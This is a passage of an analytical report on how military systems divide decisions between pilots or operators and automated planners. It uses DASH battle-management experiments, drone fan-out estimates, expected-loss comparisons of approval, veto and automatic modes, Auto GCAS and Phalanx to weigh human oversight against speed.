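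Ohlund acknowledged other limits. The organisers set problems outside the operators' normal training, and gave them about 20 pages of briefing documents and an hour to work under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read it. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. The 48 percent figure comes from stressed people working on unfamiliar problems, and experienced staff doing their usual work would probably do better.

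The organisers also couldn't fully simulate the weather, and introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the software could now account for weather, which Claude had given as an example of what the DASH-2 tools missed.

The published accounts of these experiments show how good the plans were, but none reports how often people caught bad plans or rejected good ones, which is what a designer of an accept-or-reject interface most needs to know. This gap is worrying because fewer than half of the operators' own plans in DASH-3 were viable, and it isn't obvious that the same people would spot what was wrong with the machine's. Judging a plan may be easier than making one, but to find out, the Air Force would have to plant some bad plans among those the operators review.

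The evidence on mental load is just as limited. A team from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected workload data during DASH-2, but the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives no workload figures. After a later DASH event, the laboratory's lead scientist for the series said that a well-designed human-machine team could free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which reports the remark, gives no numbers either. The claim is plausible, but the results published so far are about speed and output.

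Another way to divide the work is for software to draft plans that people finish, as happened in DASH-3. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. An interface with only accept and reject buttons doesn't allow this, so a pilot who likes most of a plan must either accept its bad parts or reject all of it.

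### Checking takes back the time

The DASH-2 figures make it possible to estimate how much of the gain would survive if people checked the plans. Suppose that checking one option takes 60 seconds. This is an assumption, since the Air Force hasn't published a measured time. The total is then 8 seconds for the software plus 60 seconds for each option that a person checks:

| Options checked | Total time | Gain over 16 minutes of staff work |
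|---|---|---|
| None | 8 seconds | 120-fold |
| 1 | 68 seconds | 14-fold |
| 3 | 188 seconds | 5-fold |
| 10 | 608 seconds | 1.6-fold |

Checking all ten options uses up nearly all of the gain. An instant planner would cut the total only from 608 seconds to 600, while halving the time for each check would cut it to 308.

The table slightly favours the staff, because it assumes their three plans need no checking, and DASH-3 suggests that they do. If checking each of those plans also takes a minute, the staff need 19 minutes in all, and the gain from software with all ten options checked rises to 1.9-fold, still far below 120-fold.

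A better method is to check the options in ranked order and stop at the first sound one. If 70 percent of the plans are sound, as with the DASH-2 company's tool, a person checks 1.4 plans on average and finishes in about 94 seconds, a ten-fold gain. At 97 percent, the average falls to about 70 seconds. The person may miss a better plan further down the list, but when time is short, that usually matters less than getting a sound plan quickly.

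This calculation assumes that the person recognises every bad plan and that each plan is good or bad independently of the others. The second assumption is often false. Software that ignores cloud will ignore it in all ten plans, so a person who rejects the first will get the same fault in the second, whether or not they notice it.

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger experiment called MASH, which linked three kinds of tool into one workflow. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes one tool that identified what was going on, a second that matched weapons and other capabilities to it, and a third that generated courses of action. Errors can build up along such a chain. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 percent of the time. The person who sees the final plan may have no sign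 of which tool went wrong.

In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Capt. Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, says that a single task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, and Ohlund's staff were still analysing the data when DefenseScoop reported on the event. Even if the speed-up is real, the battle managers could get far more done without being any less busy. If they did five tasks an hour, each with ten options that took a minute apiece to check, they would spend 50 minutes of every hour checking.

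Some of the load also moves to other people. Ohlund explained that an air battle manager has no authority to order an action in space or cyberspace, and prepares options for a commander who does. A team that finishes five times as many tasks can send that commander five times as many decisions. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the experiments, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the number of decisions available "is great" and that they come faster and faster. A designer who measures only the battle manager's workload could miss that the commander now has too much to approve.

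The pilot in the drone scene has 12 seconds for everything, so he or she cannot spend a minute on each option. In 12 seconds, a pilot might check one or two points of a single plan, so the software has to do more than shorten the list of options.

### Clumsy automation

Automation can lower a pilot's average workload by saving work at quiet times, yet add work at the busiest times. Cockpit researchers call this **clumsy automation**. Olson found that highly automated cockpits had changed pilots' overall workload very little but had shifted it between phases of flight. At cruising altitude, where the crew already had time to spare, the flight computer took over most of the navigation. During departure and arrival, when controllers often change an aircraft's route and altitude, the crew had to type each change into the computer on top of their other work.

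The crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how dividing work between a crew and a computer can go wrong. The crew had accepted an unexpected offer to land straight ahead from the north, which left them short of time. They meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer took to mean a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft began to turn almost all the way round while descending among mountains. Olson notes that the crew needed nearly a minute to realise they were heading the wrong way, and the aircraft hit a mountain. The computer had reduced their work for most of the flight but required careful typing during the few minutes when they were least able to do it.

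An accept-or-reject interface can easily be clumsy in this sense. On the way to the target, the software in the drone scene keeps the formation in position and the pilot has almost nothing to approve. When the radar appears, the software may prompt the pilot to respond to a new route, a jamming task, a scouting task and perhaps a fuel warning, all within seconds. It could still reduce the pilot's average workload over a two-hour mission, even though so many of its requests come at once.

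To avoid this, a designer should measure load minute by minute and judge the system by its busiest minutes. The software can delay non-urgent questions, such as one about fuel for the flight home. Advance approval, as in Pilot's Associate, can move foreseeable questions into the quiet period. Jobs that must stay in the busy period should need as little typing and menu-searching as possible. In one study that Olson cites, more than 75 percent of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation came from trouble reprogramming it, and fewer than 25 percent from trouble taking manual control.

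A pilot can also have too little to do during quiet periods. People work best at a moderate load, and bored pilots monitor automation badly. If the system does everything on the way to the target, the pilot may have to deal with a crisis without any warm-up. Answering a few useful questions early in the flight could help the pilot stay alert and prepare for harder decisions.

Cockpit automation can still reduce the pilot's load. Olson also reports that automation can make pilots better at noticing failures during instrument approaches, as long as it lowers their workload without hiding what the aircraft is doing. Other research suggests that pilots who do not have to handle detailed control can keep better track of the route and the hazards ahead.

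### How many drones one pilot can direct

Robotics researchers use a ratio called **fan-out** to estimate how many robots one person can direct. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003:

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time needed to instruct it) + 1

The time a robot can work alone ends when its performance falls below an acceptable level. Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and the pilot needs 20 seconds to instruct it. Fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1, or 4. While the first drone works alone, the pilot instructs the other three for 20 seconds each, then returns to the first as its 60 seconds end.

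This works only if no two drones need the pilot at once. In practice, two sometimes will, and one will have to wait. A waiting drone does no useful work, so the pilot gets less out of four drones than the formula predicts. The table below keeps the same averages of 60 and 20 seconds but lets both times vary randomly, as in the standard queueing model of one repairer tending several machines. It also assumes, generously, that the pilot has no other work.

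| Drones | Share of the pilot's time | Average wait for the pilot | Drones working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 5 seconds | 1.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 12 seconds | 2.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 21 seconds | 2.4 |
| 8 | 99% | 81 seconds | 3.0 |

With four drones, the average wait is longer than the 12 seconds that the pilot in the drone scene has to decide. A simple correction adds the wait to the instruction time, which lowers the estimate from four drones to about 2.5. Going from four drones to eight adds barely half a working drone and leaves the pilot no time to fly the fighter.

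Better autonomy could let one pilot control more drones. If each drone could work alone for 5 minutes and needed only 10 seconds of instruction, the formula would give 31 drones, and a pilot with eight would keep each waiting about 3 seconds on average. The higher ratios proposed for Collaborative Combat Aircraft are therefore not absurd, but they depend on both times, which the Air Force would need to measure in combat-like conditions. A drone that can work alone for 5 minutes on the way to the target may need help every 20 seconds once missiles are in the air.

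Combat also tends to make all the drones need help at once. Even in a relatively good case, where one radar threatens eight drones and each needs its own 10-second instruction, the last one waits 70 seconds. For non-military work, *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects would take up between 9 and 31 percent of one operator's time, depending on the task, but it also warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

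A single plan for the whole formation avoids this queue because the pilot answers once for all four or eight drones. This is one of the best arguments for an accept-or-reject interface. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* likewise points out that sending one command to several robots greatly reduces the time spent instructing each one. But one mistaken "accept" sends every drone the wrong way.

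Measurements of how many robots one person can direct vary widely. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises experiments by Olsen and Wood in which people assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task. The benefit of extra robots levelled off at about 8, a number Olsen and Wood expected to depend heavily on the task. In a simulated search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out was only 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. By the formula, the planning robot needed about 43 percent of a person's time and the other about 60 percent. This is direct evidence that giving the planning to the machine saves attention, although not enough for one person to direct three such robots.

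*FleetScape* (2026) shows how a designer can use measured times to estimate an operator's capacity. In pilot studies of a control system for inspection drones, each drone needed a person about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or the loss of GPS took 38 seconds, including 5 to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one person could handle about 7 drones. The researchers chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for their main study to see how people coped below and above roughly that number.

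Short trials may overestimate how many robots one person can direct. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found the task harder as more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. A fighter pilot also has to fly, navigate and watch for threats, while most participants in laboratory studies have little to do except direct robots. Without measurements from the cockpit, a designer should treat 8 as optimistic and start with two or three.

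### Choosing what to leave with the pilot

Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, a presentation from the Air Force Institute of Technology, argue that AI can't speed up a decision while leaving a person fully involved in it. If the person gathers information and weighs it alongside the machine, the decision can go no faster than the person. They also list too little time, expertise and mental capacity among the threats to a person's real control.

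The presentation recommends dividing the work by level, so that the person supervises the many small decisions and takes full part in the few large ones. For example, when an unknown aircraft must be identified as friendly, neutral or hostile, software runs the sensors, combines their data and recommends an answer while the pilot supervises. The pilot makes the final identification, and can see where the sensors disagree and decide which to trust or whether to look for more information. The presentation does not test this design, but the design gives the pilot a question that a person might be able to answer.

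In the SIGNAL Media article, Ohlund describes a less demanding role, in which the computer makes and ranks the recommendations and the person will "just make some final decisions". Ohlund calls this "human-on-the-loop", although the person may still have to approve any action before it happens. The quality of those decisions depends on the person's grounds for making them, which a ranked list doesn't supply.

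In the drone scene, the software could calculate which routes stay outside missile range, then let the pilot choose whether to jam the radar and reveal the formation or stay silent and take a longer detour. The pilot knows how much surprise matters to the mission and can decide in a few seconds. A second program with its own data should check the missile's range, because the pilot can't recalculate it in that time. A single button for approving the range, the route and all four drone tasks would mix the one thing the pilot can judge with several that the pilot can't, even though it would look simpler.

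## Choosing between approval, veto and automatic action

A pilot may be able to judge a proposed action but not have time to respond. The designer therefore has to decide, for each action the machine can propose, what happens if the pilot doesn't respond. The choice can differ between actions on the same screen, because turning away from a radar, jamming it and firing at it allow different amounts of time for a response and do different amounts of harm if they go wrong. The designer can use a time budget to check whether a person could respond in time, then compare expected losses to decide whether the response is worth waiting for.

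### Adding up the seconds

The numbers here and in the loss comparison are invented. Suppose a formation has 9 seconds between the first sign of a missile launch and the last moment a turn still works.

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Computer works out a plan | 1 | 1 |
| Pilot notices the prompt | 2 | 3 |
| Pilot reads the plan | 3 | 6 |
| Pilot decides | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Pilot presses a button | 0.5 | 8 |

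The pilot needs 7 seconds and answers at second 8, 1 second before the deadline. If a radio call distracts the pilot for 3 seconds, the answer comes at second 11, 2 seconds too late. In an approval design, the formation never turns. In a veto design whose countdown ends at second 9, it turns, but nobody has checked the plan. With automatic action, it turns at second 1, so the radio call makes no difference.

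The 7 seconds are an average, so some answers take longer. If the pilot's response times follow a bell curve, about one answer in ten comes too late with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, and nearly one in three with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Real response times usually have a longer tail on the slow side, so a designer needs to know how long the slowest answers take when the pilot has other work to do.

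A new threat can also use up the margin. If another missile appears at second 3, its deadline is second 12, but the pilot is busy with the first plan until second 8. Even a pilot who then turns to the new plan at once does not answer until second 13, one second too late.

A faster planner could save at most 1 second in this example. Letting the pilot read the plan in 1 second instead of 3 would save 2. With a budget of only 6 seconds, though, neither an approval nor a countdown gives this pilot enough time, so the pilot couldn't make real use of a veto button. The designer could then make the turn automatic, let the pilot approve that kind of turn before the mission, or not allow the machine to make it at all.

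Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, sort the designs mainly by time. They consider approval suitable for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision suits cases where a person may be too slow or doesn't need to approve every decision, and a machine may have to act alone where regular communication is impossible. Time is a sensible criterion to start with, but automatic action isn't necessarily safe just because there is too little time for approval. To judge whether it is safe, the designer also has to know how much harm a mistake could do.

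### Comparing the expected losses

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a simple method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. A designer estimates how often each would miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, then compares them, taking into account how serious each error is and how common failures are. The method can also compare modes of automation, so it can be adapted to choosing between approval, veto and automatic action.

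Let B be the loss from carrying out a bad plan and N the loss from doing nothing about the threat. Carrying out a good plan costs nothing. Assume that 3 percent of plans are bad and that 10 percent of the pilot's answers come too late. When the pilot answers in time, the catch rate is 60 percent and the false rejection rate is 5 percent. A rejection leaves no time for another plan, so it costs N whether the plan was good or bad. (The earlier test of whether approval pays treated a rejected bad plan as harmless, but here the missile is still coming.)

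Out of 10,000 plans, 300 are bad, and automatic action carries out all of them. Under the approval and veto designs, the pilot answers 9,000 plans in time, 270 of them bad. The pilot rejects 162 of the bad plans and about 437 of the good ones, and lets the other 108 bad plans through. The remaining 1,000 plans, 30 of them bad, get no answer in time. The veto design carries out all 1,000, which brings its total to 138 bad plans. The approval design drops all 1,000, including 970 good ones.

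| Design | Bad plans carried out | Times nothing happens | Expected loss per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | 300 | 0 | 0.03B |
| Veto | 138 | 599 | 0.0138B + 0.060N |
| Approval | 108 | 1,599 | 0.0108B + 0.160N |

Automatic action and veto lead to the same expected harm when 0.0162B = 0.060N, so B is about 3.7N. Veto and approval lead to the same expected harm when 0.003B = 0.1N, so B is about 33N. Automatic action is therefore the best of the three when a bad plan does less than about 3.7 times as much harm as doing nothing. Veto is best between about 3.7 and 33 times, and approval is best above that.

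Some worked values, with a column for a machine that never acts, show how much the choice matters:

| Loss from a bad plan | Automatic action | Veto | Approval | Never acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2N | 0.06N | 0.09N | 0.18N | 1N |
| 10N | 0.30N | 0.20N | 0.27N | 1N |
| 50N | 1.50N | 0.75N | 0.70N | 1N |
| 100N | 3.00N | 1.44N | 1.24N | 1N |

In the bottom row, approval is the best of the three designs but still worse than having no machine. Under these assumptions, approval becomes worse than no machine once B passes about 78N, because the pilot lets through 40 percent of the bad plans. If a mistake would do that much harm, adding an approval button doesn't make the machine worth using, and the designer needs a much better planner or a much better check.

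With p for the share of bad plans, c for the catch rate and f for the false rejection rate, the two dividing lines are:

- automatic action and veto are equal when B ÷ N = 1 + (1 − p)f ÷ (pc)
- veto and approval are equal when B ÷ N = 1 ÷ p

The second formula is short because veto and approval differ only when the pilot doesn't answer in time. The veto design then carries out an unchecked plan, with an average loss of p × B, and the approval design does nothing, with a loss of N. The share of late answers affects how much a designer loses by choosing the wrong design, but not which design is right, so it appears in neither formula. It does affect which design is right when there is no time for a usable veto, which leaves only automatic action and approval. With 10 percent of answers late, the dividing line between those two is about 8.3N.

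The other inputs can move the lines a long way:

| Change to the assumptions | Automatic action best below | Approval beats veto above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7N | 33N |
| Catch rate of 20% instead of 60% | 9.1N | 33N |
| False rejection rate of 20% instead of 5% | 11.8N | 33N |
| 1% of plans bad instead of 3% | 9.3N | 100N |
| 10% of plans bad instead of 3% | 1.8N | 10N |

### The weakest assumptions

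The least plausible assumption is that the unanswered plans are no worse than the rest. A crowded, confusing scene delays the pilot's response and also makes the software more likely to err. If 20 percent of the unanswered plans are bad, the threshold above which approval beats veto falls from 33N to 5N. Measuring the planner's error rate over a whole mission, rather than in its busiest minutes, will therefore make the veto design look better than it is.

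The catch rate is almost as uncertain. The calculation assumes 60 percent for both designs, but pilots may look harder at a plan they have to approve than at one that will go ahead unless they veto it. If the catch rate were 60 percent with approval and 40 percent with a veto, approval would be the better choice from about 12.5N. But if pressing "accept" became a habit, the catch rate could be lower with approval than with a veto.

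B and N are also averages over events that may be very different. One bad plan leads to a needless detour, while another sends the formation among friendly aircraft. Doing nothing may be fatal if the radar is real but harmless if it's a decoy. An average over turning, jamming and firing doesn't describe any of them accurately, so it's better to make a separate calculation for each kind of action.

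The calculation also assigns no loss to waiting, although the veto design in the 9-second example can act up to 8 seconds later than automatic action. If that delay added a loss of only 2 percent of N each time, the line between automatic action and veto would move from 3.7N to 4.9N. Expected loss also gives one disaster the same weight as many small losses that add up to it, but a commander may reasonably refuse even a small chance of shooting down an airliner, whatever the average.

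These doubts make the exact thresholds unreliable, but some choices, such as the one for the F-16's protection against hitting the ground, are far enough from the thresholds that the doubts don't change them.

### Auto GCAS: when a warning isn't enough

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. It acts automatically, at level 7 on the ten-level scale, but the pilot can interrupt it. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014 to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 fatalities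 to this cause.

The Air Force had tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different manual warning systems, yet its accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. The warnings couldn't help a pilot who was unconscious or otherwise unable to recover the aircraft, and they often sounded so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

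Hard turns drain blood from a pilot's head and can cause a blackout. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average at 12 seconds of incapacitation and another 15 seconds of recovery. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, eight times the force of gravity. The instructor radioed "Two recover" repeatedly and in time, but the student couldn't hear the warnings as the jet fell from more than 3 miles up to below 4,400 feet. The student had less than 4 seconds to live when Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb.

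An unconscious pilot cannot answer in time, so an approval design would do nothing and lose both pilot and jet. A needless pull-up usually interrupts an attack run or spoils a manoeuvre. B is then a small fraction of N, far below 3.7N, and automatic action is the better choice even if the other estimates are badly wrong.

### Predicting the crash

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system fixes the aircraft's position by satellite and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead and builds a profile of the highest points. It also keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. When this path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft is clear. Hobbs and Li note that the software uses no machine learning. They list its simple, familiar manoeuvre among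 the features that make it safe, because a pilot can understand what the aircraft is doing.

A fixed minimum altitude would be easier to program but would suit few situations. A jet in a steep, fast dive may be beyond saving at a height where a jet in level flight is safe. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-22's designers still chose a preset altitude for their version and kept only the automatic recovery manoeuvres from the laboratory's software.

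### Waiting until the last moment

Burns's team had pilots dive at the ground at many different angles and found that the pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to the point of no return. The team set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too late for a pilot to save the aircraft unaided but early enough for the computer. A pilot who intends to pull up will normally have done so at least 0.7 seconds before the system acts.

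This timing gives the pilot nearly all the available time to act. It also makes the pilot's inaction informative, because a pilot who is still heading for the ground with half a second left is almost certainly unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. In the drone scene, silence is much less informative, because a pilot who hasn't answered may be reading the plan, thinking of a better one or deliberately staying on the old route.

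An aircraft that acts late to avoid the ground must manoeuvre hard. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, report a consensus that a recovery must be "timely and aggressive" to avoid being a nuisance. In their mathematical definition, the aircraft's closest approach to the ground must equal a preset safety buffer, and at least one control command must be at its permitted maximum until the aircraft reaches that point.

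A rough calculation shows why the two conditions go together. In a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, an aircraft that pulls up at 5 g loses about 210 metres of height before it levels out, ignoring the roll and any change of speed. At 3 g it loses about 430 metres. The gentler pull would have to begin about 1.7 seconds earlier, when pilots still want control, and they would find the system interfering with dives they could manage themselves.

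### Limiting nuisance activations

A nuisance activation, in which the aircraft takes over when the pilot didn't need it to, does little harm each time. But it can lead pilots to turn the system off, which removes its benefit and leaves the aircraft relying on warnings again. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which a pilot thought one mistake by the automation would probably be enough for pilots to do this.

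The designers therefore ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts the system's whole purpose last. Shapiro explains that doing no harm means keeping the aircraft under control and within its own and the pilot's physical limits. Not interfering means letting the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the detailed requirements. The recovery must not start:

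- during landing or aerial refuelling
- when the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high relative to its direction of flight
- when a subsystem that Auto GCAS depends on has failed

Each of these exceptions gives up some protection. An F-16 can hit the ground while landing, but a landing aircraft is supposed to get close to the ground, and users would soon switch off a system that pulled up during every approach. The same list requires the terrain map to be accurate enough to support safe flight without nuisance activations, since a hill drawn too high would trigger a needless climb. After test flights in 2010, engineers also adjusted the predicted paths, safety buffers, recoveries and pilot displays. Fabara reports that the changes were meant both to extend the protection and to reduce the potential for nuisance activations.

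Shapiro reports that by the end of testing that year, the laboratory had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, but it does not show how often the system would annoy pilots, which depends on how they fly in training and combat.

Newer designs may get similar results with less computing. Altunkaya and Özkol's method limits the pilot's commands as the aircraft nears the ground, using the aircraft's current state instead of predicting a whole path. It avoided a crash in 849 of 850 simulated dives. The simulations used a mathematical model of an F-16, so they can't show whether pilots would tolerate the interventions.

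### How the pilot can override it

The pilot can stop a recovery at any time, switch the whole system off or choose how much protection it gives. Converging chevrons on the head-up display and a sound warn the pilot that the system is about to act. A conscious pilot can also help with the recovery. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g, recovering faster than the automatic 5 g would have done. A pilot who can't tell which way is up can start the recovery by hand with a related function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System.

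At Nagoya, the crew fought an autopilot that they couldn't override by pushing on the controls. Auto GCAS doesn't have that problem, but its override has only limited use as a veto, because a pilot with less than a second left can't check the terrain map and decide whether the computer is right. The pilot can still stop a plainly unnecessary recovery, and can decide more carefully before the dive begins whether to have the system on.

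### Counting the saves

In August 2026, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* still credited the system with 12 saves, covering 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Hobbs and Li reported the same numbers in 2023, so either there have been no new F-16 saves since then or the public count is out of date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

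F-22s add one to three more saves. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. Lockheed Martin regarded one as a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. The dispute is hard to settle because counting a save means judging what would have happened otherwise, and a pilot might have woken up or looked up just in time.

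In 2012 the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the aircraft's remaining life. Even by the lower counts, it has already saved more than 10 people. In an article about a congressionally mandated report on military aviation safety, AFRL quotes Kevin Price, one of its fighter specialists, as saying that the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 versions that first received it. Price had an interest in the project's success, and a fall in crashes per flight hour would be better evidence than a list of rescues. But the earlier warnings had produced no measurable fall, and some of the pilots Auto GCAS saved were in no condition to respond to another warning.

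The US Navy relied on warnings for longer. Its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare jets had a system that alerted pilots to terrain and showed them how to avoid it, but left the recovery to them. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), the Navy has since said that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. For the Marine Corps' older Hornets, one squadron flew 16 test flights over flat desert and mountains solely to check that a new automatic version didn't activate falsely. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that the Navy would begin fitting automatic recovery to Super Hornets and Growlers.

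### Why the result doesn't carry over to weapons

Auto GCAS shows that a machine can safely take a life-or-death action without the pilot's approval. The case for automating weapons in the same way is weaker, because the conditions that make automatic action so attractive in Auto GCAS are mostly missing when the action is firing a weapon.

Engineers can map a mountain in advance, and it will be in the same place next week, but an opponent can study what makes the software fire and then imitate it. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) makes this point about swarms of uncrewed vehicles, which have to work against an intelligent adversary who may use decoys, false signals and electronic or cyber attacks. In the loss comparison, the enemy can raise p, the share of bad plans, after the designer has measured it. A test with 1,670 successes against terrain predicts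 the next flight fairly well, but the same number of successes against last year's decoys is a much weaker guide to how the software will handle this year's.

A pilot can also cancel an unnecessary pull-up and carry on, but no one can undo a missile hit on a friendly aircraft. Nearly every conscious pilot wants to avoid the ground, but a pilot may have a very good reason not to shoot at a radar contact. An automatic weapon designed to treat hesitation as incapacity would override the judgement that the person is there to provide.

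Even collision avoidance becomes harder when the other object moves. The laboratory's system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres and coordinates the two jets' recovery by data link. The laboratory designed the system for training flights, and enemy aircraft won't exchange data with it.

Some defensive weapons, such as those that protect a ship against an incoming missile, still come close to the conditions that favour automatic action.

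### Automatic modes in ship defence

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the US Navy's close-in weapons exist to provide automated responses faster than humans can react. In automatic mode, the gun's computer searches for targets, tracks them, identifies threats, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a manual override remains available. In manual mode, the computer still identifies the threat but gives a "recommend fire" indication, and the gun doesn't fire until an operator acts. The setting therefore determines whether the weapon needs approval or acts automatically.

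NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* gives ranges for an early version in automatic control. The gun ranked the first six threats it saw at about 9,100 metres and opened fire at about 3,600 metres. With assumed missile speeds, these distances give the operator's time budget:

| Missile speed | Time from ranking to opening fire | Time from opening fire to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
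| 900 metres per second | 6 seconds | 4 seconds |

An operator who needs 7 seconds to check a target could stop the gun before it fired on the slower missile, but would still be deciding when it fired on the faster one. If the operator saw a "recommend fire" signal only at 3,600 metres and took 7 seconds to respond, the faster missile would hit the ship 3 seconds before the response. The operator would fall further behind if several missiles came at once, because the gun can rank six threats while the operator is reading about one.

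The crew still has a meaningful choice about when to switch to automatic mode. Far out at sea, under attack and with no friendly aircraft nearby, the expected harm from not firing is very large and a wrong shot is unlikely, so automatic mode is easy to defend. Near a civilian air route in peacetime, hardly any approaching objects are missiles, so doing nothing is nearly always harmless, and a wrong shot could bring down an airliner. The same software should therefore act automatically in the first situation but require approval in the second, and someone has to notice when the ship has moved from the first to the second.

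According to National Security Journal, a Phalanx once locked on to a friendly American jet and opened fire. A single incident can't show how often the gun fires at the wrong target, but it does show that even a short-range defensive weapon can endanger friendly forces. Keeping friendly aircraft out of the gun's engagement area reduces that risk without taking any of the operator's time.

Many armed forces have accepted this kind of arrangement. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defences with supervised automatic modes for attacks that leave too little time for a person to respond. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows them, and the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles have both automatic and manual firing modes. According to SIPRI, Israel's Iron Dome estimates where an incoming missile will explode and may suggest letting it through if it threatens nothing important. This amounts to estimating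 N for each missile, so the crew doesn't have to deal with missiles that would land in an empty field or use interceptors on them.

### What airline pilots prefer

A survey asked 206 airline pilots about approval, veto and automatic designs. They preferred to keep their right of approval, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards veto when time was short, they were busy or the task wasn't critical.

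The loss comparison supports the shift for less critical tasks, where a bad plan does little harm. It also helps explain why time pressure matters to pilots even though the share of late answers doesn't move the dividing lines. With B at 10N, approval adds 0.007N of loss per plan compared with veto when 1 percent of answers are late, 0.07N when 10 percent are, and 0.28N when 40 percent are. Pilots who are rarely late can therefore have the control they prefer with almost no added loss.

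In combat, a decision to fire is often both critical, which favours approval, and urgent, which favours a veto. The survey can't show which preference should prevail, and its respondents were pilots on passenger flights who were not under fire.

Their experience deserves more attention than their preferences. About 78 percent had been surprised by something the automation did, and many found overriding it too easy, too difficult or both. The same pilot could have both complaints, for example after disconnecting one function by brushing against a control and having to search through menus to stop another. A veto must be hard to trigger by accident but quick enough to use within the countdown.

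### The double bind of a veto

Veto designs seem to combine the speed of automation with a person's judgement, because the person steps in only when something is wrong. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examined what this role would involve for air traffic controllers. Under the free flight proposals, aircraft would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases.

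The researchers trained four working controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot in the proposed rules, then gave them an incident to solve. Two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting. Its pilot had just reported starting to climb, so nobody knew its height. It was also unclear whether the aircraft would continue to its home base or land somewhere nearer.

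One controller wanted to take command of all the incoming aircraft at once, but another said this would be "a mad scramble". They considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre beforehand, but thought the messages would overwhelm a busy controller. Taking over only the nearest aircraft would leave some under control and others free in the same airspace, which might push them together. A general warning to the traffic would help little, because no one could predict what the silent aircraft would do. The group agreed on none of these options, and one member finally asked whether they had to do anything.

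Dekker and Woods described a double bind in air traffic control. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify restricting traffic, and has to restrict many aircraft because it isn't clear which are in danger. A controller who waits has better evidence, but by then the problem is well under way and there may be little left to do. They didn't think training could remove this dilemma.

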